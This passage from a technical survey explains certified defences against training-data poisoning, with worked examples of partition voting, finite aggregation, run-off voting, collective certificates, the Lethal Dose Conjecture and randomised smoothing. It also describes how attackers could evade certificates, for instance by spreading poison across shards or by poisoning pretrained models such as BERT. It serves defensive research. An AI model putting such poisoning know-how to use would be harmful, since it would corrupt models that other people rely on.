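Balcan and Blum (2022), in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks*, criticise earlier certificates for guaranteeing only stability, and show how a learner can certify that a prediction is correct. They first assume that some classifier would label all the uncorrupted data perfectly, then extend the results to cases where none would. A proof of correctness needs an assumption about how the right answers relate to the data, which a proof of stability can do without because it concerns only the training procedure.

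A deployed system doesn't know the right label for a new input, so it cannot limit its certificates to correct predictions. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021) accordingly requires the claim of robustness to be true whether the prediction is right or wrong. On a test set, where the labels are available, researchers can check both properties. Certified accuracy at budget r is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certified radius of at least r. Take ten test images with these results:

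| Number of images | Prediction | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Correct | 12 |
| 3 | Correct | 5 |
| 1 | Correct | 0 |
| 1 | Wrong | 20 |
| 1 | Wrong | 2 |

Clean accuracy is 80%, because eight of the ten predictions are correct. At a budget of 5, eight predictions are stable, but one of these is wrong, so certified accuracy is 70%. Certified accuracy falls to 40% at a budget of 10 and to zero at 13, although the wrong prediction with radius 20 is still certified. A certified accuracy figure is therefore incomplete without its budget. Researchers also report the budget at which certified accuracy falls to 50%, as in the figures of 20 and 176 for traffic signs.

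Certified accuracy is a cautious measure because, as Levine and Feizi explain, it allows the attacker to use the whole budget separately on each test input. In the example, the attacker could make one set of five changes against the first image and a different set against the second. A real attacker has to poison the data once and use the same changes against every input, so accuracy under a single attack of five changes is at least 70% and may be higher.

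### Guarantees for average accuracy

Some certificates cover a model's average performance but not its individual predictions. Steinhardt and colleagues developed one for classifiers that discard outliers and then train on the remaining data. In their threat model, the attacker adds εn poisoned examples to n clean ones, so ε = 0.03 means poison equal to 3% of the clean set. The attacker cannot alter or remove clean examples.

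Their bound follows from how training works. Take any setting of the model's parameters, θ, and define

U(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε × the largest loss of θ on any example the filter accepts

No poisoned example that passes the filter can have a loss above that maximum, so the combined loss of θ on clean and poisoned data is at most U(θ). Training chooses the parameters with the lowest combined loss, so the trained model's combined loss is no higher than that of θ. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone is also at most U(θ). This holds for every θ, so searching for one that makes U(θ) small gives a tighter bound. The search alternates between finding the accepted example that θ fits worst and adjusting θ to fit it better. The examples it finds also make up an attack, so the same computation gives an upper bound from the proof and a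 lower bound from the attack.

To turn this into a limit on the model's errors in use, the researchers assume that the model performs about as well on new data as on its clean training data, and that removing unusual clean examples does not change it much. They therefore call the bounds approximate.

They tested linear classifiers on two image tasks, distinguishing the digits 1 and 7 and distinguishing dogs from fish. The filter removed examples far from the true average of their class, which a real defender would not know. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the certified limits on the error rate were 7% for the digits and 10% for the animals, and no attack they tried pushed the error rate above 4%. When the filter had to estimate the averages from the poisoned data, an attack of the same size raised the error rate on the digits from 1% to 40%. On the IMDB film reviews, poison equal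 to 3% of the data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%, even though the filter knew the true averages. The upper bounds for text were far above the error rates the attacks reached, so the worst case remained uncertain.

The method requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend it for assessing a defence during design, not as a guarantee for a deployed model. The proof also holds only for convex losses, for which training can reliably find the best parameters. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and an attacker might steer their training towards a poor solution.

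A limit on the average error also does not rule out a targeted attack. With an error rate of at most 7%, an attacker could still get one chosen malware file past the detector every time. The limit depends on new inputs resembling the training data, whereas a certificate for a single prediction applies to that input however unusual it is. Adding up certificates for single predictions gives a guarantee about accuracy on a test set, as in the ten-image example, but a limit on average error does not guarantee any single prediction.

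### Probabilistic and incomplete certificates

Levine and Feizi's certificates are deterministic, meaning the conclusion is certain if the assumptions hold. Methods that rely on random sampling usually give probabilistic certificates. An exact certificate would require the votes of an enormous number of randomly trained models, so the developer trains a sample and estimates the result. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and set the permitted chance of error, written α, to 0.001.

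The chance of error, α, comes from the defender's random draws, so α = 0.001 does not mean that one attack in a thousand succeeds. An unlucky sample can make the vote look more decisive than it is, and the certificate may then be false. If α applies to each prediction separately, up to ten of every 10,000 certificates would be false on average. The calculation also assumes that the attacker cannot predict the draws. An attacker who could predict them might choose poison that the sampled models happen to miss.

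A certification method is sound if it never certifies a prediction that an attack could change, and complete if it certifies every prediction that no attack could change. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) describes its certificates as sound but potentially incomplete. The method replaces the exact set of models that poisoning could produce with a larger set that contains it and is easier to calculate. If every model in the larger set gives the same answer, so does every model that poisoning could produce. If some models in the larger set disagree, the method does not certify the prediction, even when the disagreement comes only from models that no attacker could produce and the prediction is therefore safe.

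A certified radius is a lower bound on the number of changes an attacker needs, so a radius of 9 does not mean that 10 changes would succeed. A new proof can raise certified accuracy without changing the model.

### How large the budget should be

None of these proofs establishes how many examples an attacker controls. Wang and Feizi note that existing defences often tolerate poisoning of no more than about 0.1% of the dataset, and that a fixed count may be a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Someone who can post one poisoned page can usually post a thousand, and one person can pose as many users. The 1,000 images that Carlini and colleagues replaced in their copy of LAION-400M would count as 2,000 changes under the general rule.

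A budget should therefore start from the sources of the data. If one hospital contributes 1,000 of the 20,000 records in a shared dataset, protecting the other participants in case it is compromised requires a budget of 1,000 altered records, or 2,000 changes. The participants could instead count hospitals and ask for a certificate that holds if any one of them is malicious. The formula works for either unit, as long as the proof uses the same one. Data from a trusted source need not count. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* includes a method for this case that samples only from the suspect data and gives every model all of the trusted data.

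Wang and Feizi propose limiting the attacker's time instead. They give each example a date, such as when a user created it or when the developer first saw it, and measure an attack in two ways. Earliness is the time from the first poisoned example to the end of data collection, and duration is the time from the first poisoned example to the last. Both measures include the first and last periods. If an attacker is active from March to May and collection ends in August, the earliness is six months and the duration is three. While active, the attacker may insert or delete any number of examples.

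One defence trains a new model on each month's data and takes a vote among the latest 24. It was tested on 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017, which had to be sorted into 41 categories. An attack that began 11 months before the end of collection can affect only 11 of the 24 models, so it cannot change the result if a large enough majority of the other 13 agree. For a sizeable share of the test headlines, the answer was provably safe from attacks that began as much as 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted as long as 6 to 9 months. Even without an attack, a model trained on the latest month classified only 54% of headlines correctly.

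This guarantee depends on Wang and Feizi's assumption that an attacker cannot give a poisoned example a date from before the attack began. The assumption is reasonable for a news site that dates its own articles. It would fail for a list of links if the developer dated each picture by when the compiler added its link, because someone who buys an expired domain can put new pictures at old addresses. Using the date on which the developer downloaded each picture would avoid this problem. An attacker who plants poison for two years would still exceed any limit of a few months.

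### Attackers who react during training

Some models are trained continually. A company may keep updating a chatbot with its users' ratings, for example, and an attacker can watch how the chatbot changes before submitting the next rating. The formula at the start of this section covers this attacker in principle, because it holds however the attacker chose the changes. But the budget is fixed, and poisoned ratings accumulate until they exceed it. If 1% of 1,000 daily ratings are malicious, ten poisoned examples arrive each day, and a budget of 50 insertions is used up in five days.

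*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) assumes a limit on the rate of poisoning instead of the total. Examples arrive one at a time, and the model updates its parameters after each. Each example has a fixed probability ε of coming from the attacker, who has seen every previous state of the model and may submit anything within an allowed set. The certificate gives an upper bound on the model's long-run average loss.

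The proof uses a function λ that assigns a number to every possible state of the model. Suppose that for some constant C, the following holds in every state and for every poisoned example the attacker may submit:

current loss + expected λ after the next update − current λ ≤ C

Adding up these inequalities over many updates cancels nearly all the λ terms, because the value after one update is the starting value for the next. Only the first and last terms remain, and their effect on the average shrinks to zero as long as λ stays bounded. The long-run average loss is therefore at most C, whatever the attacker's strategy. Any suitable λ gives a valid bound, and the researchers use optimisation to find a λ that makes C small.

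Bose and colleagues derived this guarantee for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. On two-class image tasks with poisoning rates of 1% to 5%, the losses from the attacks they tried stayed below the certified limits. They also applied the method to a linear model that predicts how helpful people will find a chatbot's response. They leave deep neural networks to future work. Because the guarantee covers a long-run average, the model can still do badly for a while, and no particular prediction is protected. The guarantee also no longer holds if the attacker can add enough poisoned data to raise the rate above ε.

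### What falls outside the proof

A certificate guarantees nothing against attacks that exceed its budget, and it assumes that the developer runs the stated training procedure and deploys the model it produces. If an attacker tampers with the training program or edits the parameters after training, the proof no longer applies to the deployed model.

The guarantee also excludes data that the budget does not count. Many developers start from a model that somebody else trained on a much larger dataset. Wang and Feizi used RoBERTa, an existing language model, to turn headlines into numbers before training their own classifiers. Their certificates cover changes to the headlines but not to the text used to train RoBERTa. Bose and colleagues used a similar model, BERT, for the chatbot responses. An attacker who poisoned the training data of either model could influence the results without using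 any of the certified budget.

Developers can also accidentally leave some of the poison's influence out of the proof. If a developer tries several settings on the received data and keeps the best, the poison can affect the choice of settings, so the proof has to treat that choice as part of f. Levine and Feizi found a small leak of this kind in the code they had adapted. Their proof requires each model in the vote to depend only on its own part of the data, but the code scaled the images using statistics calculated from the entire training set, so one poisoned image could have slightly affected every model. They corrected the code to calculate the statistics separately for each part.

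## Certificates from models that vote

In the election described earlier, each switched ballot narrowed A's lead by only two votes, so a small fraud could not overturn a large lead. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020, applies the same arithmetic to classifiers. The developer splits the training data into parts that share no examples, trains one model on each part, and has the models vote on each input. A poisoned example reaches only one model, so it can corrupt only one vote.

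### How Deep Partition Aggregation works

The developer first decides how many parts, called shards, to divide the training set into. A hash function, here meaning any fixed rule that turns an example into a whole number, determines which shard each example goes to. For images, Levine and Feizi add up all the pixel values, divide by the number of shards and take the remainder. With 50 shards, an image whose pixel values add up to 30,517 has a remainder of 17 and goes to shard 17.

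The developer then trains a separate model, called a base model, on each shard. For each new input, every base model predicts a class, and the class with the most votes becomes the answer. Each class has a fixed number, and ties go to the class with the lower number. Levine and Feizi designed the method for classifiers, but *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) proposes using the same kind of vote to choose each fragment of text that a language model generates.

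### Why the vote yields a certificate

Suppose an attacker inserts or deletes one training example. The hash assigns that example to one shard, so the other shards don't change. Because training is deterministic, an unchanged shard produces the same base model, which casts the same vote. An attacker who makes r such changes can therefore alter at most r votes.

Let c be the winning class, with n_c votes, and let c' be a rival, with n_c' votes. An altered vote does the most damage if it moves from c to c', because c loses a vote, c' gains one, and the lead shrinks by 2. After r changes, the lead is still at least n_c − n_c' − 2r. Class c wins if this number is positive, or if it is zero and c has the lower class number. To cover both cases, let t(c') be 1 if c' would win a tie against c, and 0 if it would lose one. Then c' cannot overtake c as long as

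n_c − n_c' − 2r ≥ t(c')

The certificate has to hold against every rival, so the strongest one sets the limit. Solving for r and rounding down to a whole number gives the certified radius:

r = ⌊(n_c − max over c' ≠ c of [n_c' + t(c')]) / 2⌋

Suppose 50 base models classify a photograph of a road sign. Thirty-one vote for "stop", 15 for "speed limit", and four for other signs, so "stop" leads by 16. Switching eight votes from "stop" to "speed limit" would produce a tie at 23 each, which goes to the class with the lower number. If that class is "stop", the radius is 8. If it is "speed limit", the formula gives (31 − 15 − 1)/2 = 7.5, which rounds down to a radius of 7.

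A replacement counts as two changes, and the old and new examples may fall in different shards, so a radius of 8 covers four replacements and a radius of 7 covers three. The pixel sum ignores the label, so an image with a flipped label stays in its shard and affects only one vote. With this hash, a radius of 8 therefore covers eight label flips, rather than the four given by the general counting rule.

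The proof holds whatever the poisoned examples contain and however many of them share a shard. An attacker who puts 10,000 examples into one shard still controls only one vote. The formula must cover the worst case, in which every poisoned example lands in a different shard. An attacker who knows the hash can arrange this by adjusting a few pixels.

### What the proof needs in practice

The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the developer instead assigned examples to shards in rotation, following file order, inserting one example at the top of the file would move every later example to the next shard and could alter all 50 models. A rule that depended on the size of the dataset would have a similar flaw.

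Training must also be deterministic, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed. They use each shard's number as the seed for its model, so that the models do not all start from the same random parameters and make the same mistakes. On MNIST with 1,200 shards, this gave a clean accuracy of 95.85%, compared with 95.33% when every model used the same seed.

Finally, the base models must not share any component that depends on the untrusted data. The scaling statistics that Levine and Feizi had to correct were a minor case. A shared feature extractor, a network that turns images into compact descriptions for the base models to classify, would be more serious. If the developer trained it on the whole dataset, a single poisoned image could influence every vote. An extractor trained on separate, trusted data would not invalidate the proof.

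Levine and Feizi's variant for label flips, whose proof assumes that the images themselves are clean, trains a shared extractor on the whole dataset. For example, to distinguish the digits 1 and 7, they divided 13,007 images into two groups by similarity and used the labels only to vote on which group was which digit. The classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct answer would have stayed the same even if 5,952 labels, nearly 46% of the total, had been flipped.

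### The original results

For general poisoning, Levine and Feizi reported the budget at which certified accuracy falls to 50%. The table gives their best result for each dataset.

| Dataset | Shards | Average images per shard | Insertions or deletions | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy of one base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 20 | 509 | 93.36% | 49.54% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 1,000 | 9 | 70.16% | 56.39% |
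| German traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 20 | 89.20% | 73.94% |

To their knowledge, no earlier method had certified individual predictions against general poisoning. But the CIFAR-10 radius of nine changes is tiny, covering four altered photographs out of 50,000. The radius is 0.85% of the training set for MNIST and about 0.05% for traffic signs.

The vote is much more accurate than the individual models, especially on MNIST. A model trained on about 20 digits misclassifies half of the test images, but the wrong votes are split among nine answers, so the correct one usually still gets the most. Models can learn something useful about digits from 20 examples but need many more for photographs, so CIFAR-10 allows fewer shards and a smaller radius.

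### The cost of small shards

With k base models, the radius can never exceed k/2, because even a unanimous vote guarantees no more than that. More shards raise this limit but leave less data for each model. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 70% with 50 shards to 56% with 250 and 45% with 1,000, while ordinary networks trained on the whole dataset have exceeded 90% for more than a decade. Clean accuracy fell even faster on the traffic signs, where going from 50 to 100 shards reduced it from 89% to 56% and reduced the radius for half the test images from 20 to 4.

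The best number of shards depends on the attack budget the developer plans for. At a budget of 20 changes to the CIFAR-10 training set, DPA certified 34% of the test images with 250 shards and only 19% with 50, even though the 50-shard version was more accurate without an attack. A developer who expects at most five changes would do better with 50 shards.

Splitting the training data into shards causes the most trouble for rare classes. The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes with an average of 912 images each, so each of 50 shards contains about 18 images of a typical sign. If a medical dataset had only 30 cases of a disease, at least 20 of the 50 shards would contain none, and the models trained on those shards could not learn to recognise it.

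Training this many models takes less time than one might expect, because each trains only on its own shard. Based on Levine and Feizi's training times per shard, the 50 CIFAR-10 models would take about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor, and the 3,000 MNIST models about 13 and a half hours. The developer can also train many of them at once. The larger burden comes after deployment, because every query has to go through every base model. A system that needs an answer in milliseconds would have to store and run 50 or 3,000 networks instead of one.

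### Giving each example to several models

DPA's formula assumes that each poisoned example takes a vote away from the winning class. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) showed that a developer can often rule this out by using each example in several models.

Finite Aggregation has two settings, k and d. The developer divides the data into kd buckets, passes each bucket to d different models, and trains kd models in all. Each model receives d buckets, so it learns from as much data as a base model in DPA with k shards. A poisoned example reaches d of the kd models, the same share as in DPA. The difference is that the developer knows which models each bucket feeds and how they voted. Models that already vote for the rival cannot help the attacker further, and models that vote for a third class can narrow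 the lead by only 1 each.

The harm that a poisoned bucket can do to c's lead over c' is therefore at most

2 × (its models that vote for c) + (its models that vote for neither c nor c')

For each rival c', the developer subtracts 1 from the lead if c' would win a tie, then ranks the buckets by this number, largest first, and counts how many can be added up before the total exceeds the lead. As before, the radius is the smallest count over all rivals.

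With k = 50 and d = 32, the road-sign vote has 1,600 models. The same proportions give "stop" 992 votes and "speed limit" 480, a lead of 512. If every bucket fed 32 models that voted "stop", each poisoned example could narrow the lead by 64, and the radius would again be 8. If instead each of the most harmful buckets feeds 26 models that voted "stop", two that voted "speed limit" and four that voted for something else, each poisoned example can narrow the lead by 56. Nine can narrow it by only 504, which is not enough to change the result, so the radius rises to 9.

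With these settings, 38% of the CIFAR-10 test images gained a larger radius, with an average increase of 1.18. Wang and colleagues report that certified accuracy rose by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on the traffic signs. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but training took up to 32 times as much computation. The largest MNIST version has 38,400 models, and every prediction uses all of them. As d increases, the method approaches one in which each model trains on a random sample of the data, which the next section covers.

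### Holding a second round

A simple majority vote also wastes information. In the road-sign example, the four models that voted for neither "stop" nor "speed limit" do not affect which of those two wins, although each model gives every class a score and so ranks one above the other. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these scores to add a second round. The first round selects the two classes with the most votes, and in the second round every model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

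If three of the four remaining models vote for "stop" in the second round, it wins by 34 votes to 16. Its lead grows from 16 to 18, so it still wins after nine altered votes instead of eight, provided that "stop" wins ties.

The certificate must also cover two other ways to change the result. The attacker might eliminate "stop" in the first round by raising two other classes above it. Suppose the four remaining votes all went to "yield". "Speed limit" then trails "stop" by 16 votes and "yield" trails it by 27. Taking a vote from "stop" and giving it to one of them narrows one gap by 2 and the other by 1, or 3 in total. The gaps add up to 43, so closing both takes at least 15 altered votes.

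The attacker might instead replace the runner-up. If "yield" would do better than "speed limit" against "stop" in the second round, the attacker may gain by taking first-round votes away from "speed limit", even though "speed limit" is the closest rival. Rezaei and colleagues calculate how many changes each of these attacks needs, and the smallest number determines the radius.

The second round requires no extra training. On CIFAR-10 with 250 shards, the two-round method took about three hours to train, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16, and it certified more images at budgets of 20 and above. Clean accuracy can fall slightly, because the second round relies on models that gave a different answer in the first.

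Rezaei and colleagues also tested a stronger version of DPA that an anonymous reviewer suggested. Boosted DPA trains several models on each shard with different random seeds and averages their scores, so each shard still has one vote. The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with k = 50.

| Method | Models | Budget 5 | Budget 10 | Budget 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 19.36% |
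| DPA with run-off | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 21.97% |
| Boosted DPA | 1,600 | 65.77% | 60.89% | 46.95% |
| Boosted DPA with run-off | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 47.61% |

According to the paper's abstract, applying the run-off to boosted DPA yields gains of up to 27 percentage points. At a budget of 20, however, boosted DPA without the run-off is already 27 points ahead of Finite Aggregation, and the run-off adds only 0.66. The boosted result is itself surprising, since boosted DPA with 16 models per shard reached only 25.97% at this budget. Doubling the number of models appears to have added 21 points, but the same doubling made almost no difference on the traffic signs, so something else about that CIFAR-10 experiment may have differed.

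### Base models that resist some poison

All these methods assume that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a base model's vote. That is often too pessimistic, since a model trained on 1,000 images may well give the same answer after one of them changes. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) introduces EnsembleCert, which also certifies the base models. If an attacker must flip at least five labels to change a particular vote, the ensemble's certificate can count five changes for that vote instead of one.

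With robust base models, a few large shards gave stronger guarantees than very many small ones. Using fewer shards also gives each model more data and means fewer models to run for each query. Experiments on single models suggested that dividing the data does not always make full use of a model type's robustness. But EnsembleCert covers only label flips, and the exact calculation for base models works only for sufficiently wide neural networks. The paper's conclusion calls for similar certificates for networks of ordinary width.

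### One budget for many inputs

Certified accuracy, as defined earlier, lets the attacker use the whole budget separately on each test input. A collective certificate removes this unrealistic advantage by considering a set of inputs together. The attacker must choose one set of shards to poison for all of them, and the certificate guarantees a minimum number of correct predictions whatever the choice.

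Ooi illustrates the difference with three models, three images and an attacker who can poison one model. The version below has two classes, and the table shows how each model votes on clean data.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Image 2 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Image 3 | Right | Wrong | Right |

Each image has a correct majority of two to one, so changing one correct vote would overturn it. No image can be certified individually, and certified accuracy is therefore 0%. But poisoning Model 1 cannot harm Image 2, which Model 1 already gets wrong. Likewise, Image 3 is safe if the attacker poisons Model 2, and Image 1 is safe if the attacker poisons Model 3. At least one of the three images stays correct whichever model the attacker poisons, so the collective certificate guarantees 33% accuracy.

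For N test inputs and a budget of r changes, the guaranteed accuracy under DPA is

1 − (1/N) × (largest number of inputs that are wrong after any r shards are poisoned)

where inputs that the clean model already gets wrong count too. With a budget of one change, the developer can simply try each shard in turn. Wang and colleagues did this for DPA on CIFAR-10 with 50 shards. Counting inputs that were certified separately gave 67.85%, while the guaranteed accuracy for the whole test set was 68.79%. With ten changes there are more than ten billion ways to choose the shards, so trying them all is impractical.

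*On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (2022) turned the search into an optimisation problem that a standard solver can handle. Ooi's thesis extends this approach to Finite Aggregation and run-off voting, and can account for base models that resist some poison. The solver calculates how many poisoned examples to put into each shard to cause the most wrong predictions. In tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the resulting certificates covered up to 14% more test samples than DPA's individual certificates, and up to 9% more than the earlier collective method.

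These gains come from a more accurate calculation and do not require retraining. The calculation can be slow, however, because solving time may rise sharply with the number of models and inputs. Ooi therefore divided the test images into batches. This loses some of the benefit, since the attacker may again use a different set of shards for each batch. With one image per batch, the method gives the same results as individual certificates.

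A collective certificate also guarantees less about any particular input. In the three-image example, one answer is sure to survive, but nobody can say which. A patient who wants to know whether poisoning could have changed the reading of their scan still needs an individual certificate.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

The gains from better voting rules have mostly been a few percentage points. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed an explanation in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecturing that the amount of poison any defence can withstand depends on how many clean examples the task requires.

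Let N be the size of the training set, and let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learning method can predict the right answer for a given input with reasonable reliability. According to the conjecture, no defence can tolerate more than a constant multiple of N/n poisoned examples while still getting that input right, but the constant is unspecified. If an input requires 1,000 clean examples and the training set has 50,000, the limit is 50 times an unknown constant, so a developer could not use it as a certificate.

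More formally, for any learning method, an attacker who knows how the clean data are generated can insert and delete examples to reduce the chance of a correct answer to that of random guessing. The number of changes this takes is, on average, at most proportional to N/n. Intuitively, if N/n examples are poisoned, n examples drawn at random contain one poisoned example on average, so a learner that needs n examples can no longer count on finding n clean ones.

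If the conjecture is true, DPA is already as good as any method can be, apart from the constant factor. Suppose the developer uses the most data-efficient learner and gives each shard n examples. There are then N/n shards. If a fraction p of the base models vote for the right class and a fraction q vote for its strongest rival, the radius is roughly

(p − q)/2 × N/n

With 50 shards, p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the radius is about 15. Better voting rules could improve the constant, but a much larger radius would require models that learn from fewer examples.

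The paper's experiments support this advice. Wang and colleagues replaced DPA's usual training with a longer schedule and richer image distortions from the AutoAugment collection. On CIFAR-10, the new base models matched the accuracy of the old ones with half as much data, so the researchers could use more shards. At a similar certified accuracy, DPA then tolerated roughly twice as many changes on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on the traffic signs. One set of distortions had been tuned on CIFAR-10 itself, so strictly speaking it is a shared component that depends on the data. Distortions tuned on ImageNet gave a similar improvement without this problem.

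A defence based on nearest neighbours, which classifies an image by the most similar training images, had seemed to contradict the conjecture because it withstood much more poison than DPA when the developer accepted low accuracy. Its advantage came from the image features it used to measure similarity. When the researchers gave DPA's base models the same features, DPA became about as robust.

Nobody has proved the conjecture in general, but Wang and colleagues prove it for two simplified tasks. In one, the learner can already sort the inputs perfectly into k groups and only has to find out which label belongs to which group. This takes on the order of k clean examples, and poisoning a share of the data on the order of 1/k defeats any method that treats all labels alike. Levine and Feizi's experiment with the digits 1 and 7 is close to this case. With only two groups, one clean label is almost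 enough, and the classifier withstood false labels on nearly half of the data. In the other task, the learner can only memorise the unrelated labels of m inputs, and the same bounds hold with m in place of k.

They also analyse classes whose examples follow isotropic Gaussian distributions (round clouds around different centres), and offer a more general argument. Suppose two possible sources of data require different answers for the same input, and let δ measure how much the sources differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely distinct. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ examples to tell the sources apart. An attacker can make data from one source look exactly like data from the other by changing δN examples on average. Tasks that need more clean data should therefore be easier to poison, as the conjecture predicts. But 1/δ is only a minimum. If a learner needs far more examples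 than that, the conjecture predicts that an attacker can succeed by changing far fewer than δN examples, which the argument does not show. The Gaussian analysis has the same gap, and *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) lists only the two simplified tasks as rigorously proven.

The 2023 paper also argues against applying the conjecture to attacks on a model's overall accuracy. Like an individual certificate, the conjecture allows the attacker a different set of poisoned examples for each input, so it may overestimate how much damage a single poisoned dataset can do.

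## Certificates from random sampling and noise

Deep Partition Aggregation uses a fixed rule to decide which examples each model learns from. Other methods randomize the training data instead. The developer makes many randomly altered copies of the training set, trains a model on each, and takes a vote among their predictions. The alteration may be a random sample of the examples, random errors in the labels, random noise in the pixels, or a combination. If an attacker changes only a few examples, the random copies are statistically close to those that clean data would have produced, so each answer's share of the vote can change only slightly.

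Researchers call this randomised smoothing. They first used it against evasion, where a classifier labels thousands of noisy versions of one photograph and the most common label wins. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, pointed out that the mathematics applies to any function, including the whole procedure that turns a training set and an input into a prediction. Let D̃ be a random copy of the training set D. The probability of answer c is

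p_c(D) = Pr[f(D̃, x) = c]

and the smoothed classifier gives the answer with the highest probability.

### Voting on random samples

Jia and colleagues published a certificate in 2021 for bagging, in which each model trains on k examples drawn at random, with replacement, from the n in the training set. The attacker may swap up to r training examples for anything.

Take 50,000 examples, samples of 100, and 50 replaced examples. A single draw picks a clean example with probability 1 − 50/50,000 = 0.999, so all 100 draws do so with probability 0.999^100, or about 0.905. Now imagine drawing the same positions from the clean dataset and from the poisoned one. About 90.5% of the time the two samples are identical and, given the same random seed, produce the same model. For the other 9.5%, the proof assumes that the attacker dictates the answer. The leading answer A can therefore lose at most 0.095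 and its closest rival B can gain at most 0.095, so no attack within the budget can reverse a margin above about 0.19. In general, the prediction is safe if

p_A − p_B > 2[1 − (1 − r/n)^k]

If "stop" has 62% of the vote and "speed limit" 30%, the margin is 0.32, and solving for r gives a certified radius of 87 replacements.

Smaller samples are less likely to contain poison, but each model learns less from them. A unanimous vote would withstand 345 replacements with samples of 100, and 34 with samples of 1,000, the size Rose and Oprea used for CIFAR-10. Even 34 is better than the maximum of 12 for 50 disjoint shards of 1,000 images. *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that when samples are very small, each model tends to favour the most common class in its sample, which splits the vote. The remedy was to balance the classes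 during training.

For replacements, this simple bound cannot be improved without more information. Rose and Oprea prove that, if the examples are all distinct and the margin is any smaller, some training algorithm with the same vote shares would be vulnerable. *A Framework* claims a tighter result than Jia and colleagues because it drops two rounding terms, but each term is smaller than 1/n^k, too small to matter in practice.

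A larger radius requires knowing more about the attacker or the learner. *A Framework* shows, for instance, that an attacker who can only insert or only delete examples is easier to resist. With the numbers above, the required margin falls from 0.19 to about 0.105 for 50 insertions and 0.095 for 50 deletions. Insertions poison some samples, but they displace votes for both answers proportionally, so the attacker cannot remove only the votes for the leading answer. A developer whose data may already contain up to 50 inserted examples needs the margin for deletions.

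### Estimating the vote

There are 50,000^100 possible samples, so the developer can only estimate the probabilities from a limited number of votes. Standard statistical methods give a lower bound for p_A and an upper bound for p_B at a chosen confidence level, and the certificate uses these bounds in place of the true values. If the bounds are too close together, the method abstains.

Rose and Oprea divided their permitted error of 0.001 among ten classes and up to 10,000 test images. Each bound therefore has at most a one in 100 million chance of failing, and every certificate on the test set is valid with at least 99.9% probability. Such strict bounds reduce the certified radius only slightly when the vote is decisive. If all 1,000 CIFAR-10 models agree, the bounds are about 0.982 and 0.018, and the radius for samples of 1,000 falls from 34 replacements to 32. Training more models makes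 this reduction smaller.

These certificates require a lot of computation mainly because many models have to be trained. Training 1,000 models on 1,000 images each means processing a million images per pass, 20 times as many as in the CIFAR-10 training set. Methods that add noise without sampling have to train every model on the full dataset.

### Noise in the labels

Rosenfeld describes a certificate against an attacker who can flip labels but cannot change the images. The developer flips each label with probability q, trains a model on the result, and repeats the process.

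Random flips help because they make the attacker's flips harder to distinguish from chance. Suppose there are two classes and each label is randomly flipped with probability q = 0.4, so it keeps its value with probability 0.6. If the attacker flips a label first, these two probabilities swap, so any particular set of noisy labels becomes at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely. After r malicious flips, the wrong answer's probability is at most 1.5^r times what it was. A starting probability of 0.001 therefore stays below one half for up to 15 flips, and one in a billion for up to 49. More exact calculations give larger radii.

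Sampling cannot establish a probability of one in a billion without training billions of models. Rosenfeld avoids this with a much simpler learner. An existing network turns each image into a list of features, and a least-squares classifier, which fits a straight-line formula to them, does the rest. With labels y_i equal to 0 or 1, its prediction for a given input is 1 when

w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + … + w_n y_n ≥ 1/2

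The weights w_i depend on the images and the input but not on the labels, so "retraining" on new random labels takes a single sum. The sum's random terms are independent, so the Chernoff bound, a standard inequality, limits how often the sum can fall on the wrong side of one half. The developer therefore needs no sampling, and the certificate holds with certainty.

Rosenfeld tested the method on the handwritten digits 1 and 7. With 4% of the labels flipped (about 520 of 13,007), certified accuracy was 75%, while an undefended network did worse than guessing. Raising q lowered accuracy when there was no attack, but it also made certified accuracy fall more slowly as the number of flips grew. Levine and Feizi's variant for label flips, described earlier, did far better on the same digits. Both methods depend on features that poisoned labels cannot affect.

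### Noise in the pixels

RAB, a method by Weber and colleagues, adds random noise from a normal distribution to every pixel of every training image. The attacker may alter any number of images, but the certificate limits the total Euclidean distance between the old and new datasets. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, the certified distance is

R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With σ = 1 and vote shares of 99% and 1%, R is about 2.33. If the attacker moves each image by a distance of 1, this covers five images (a total distance of √5, or 2.24).

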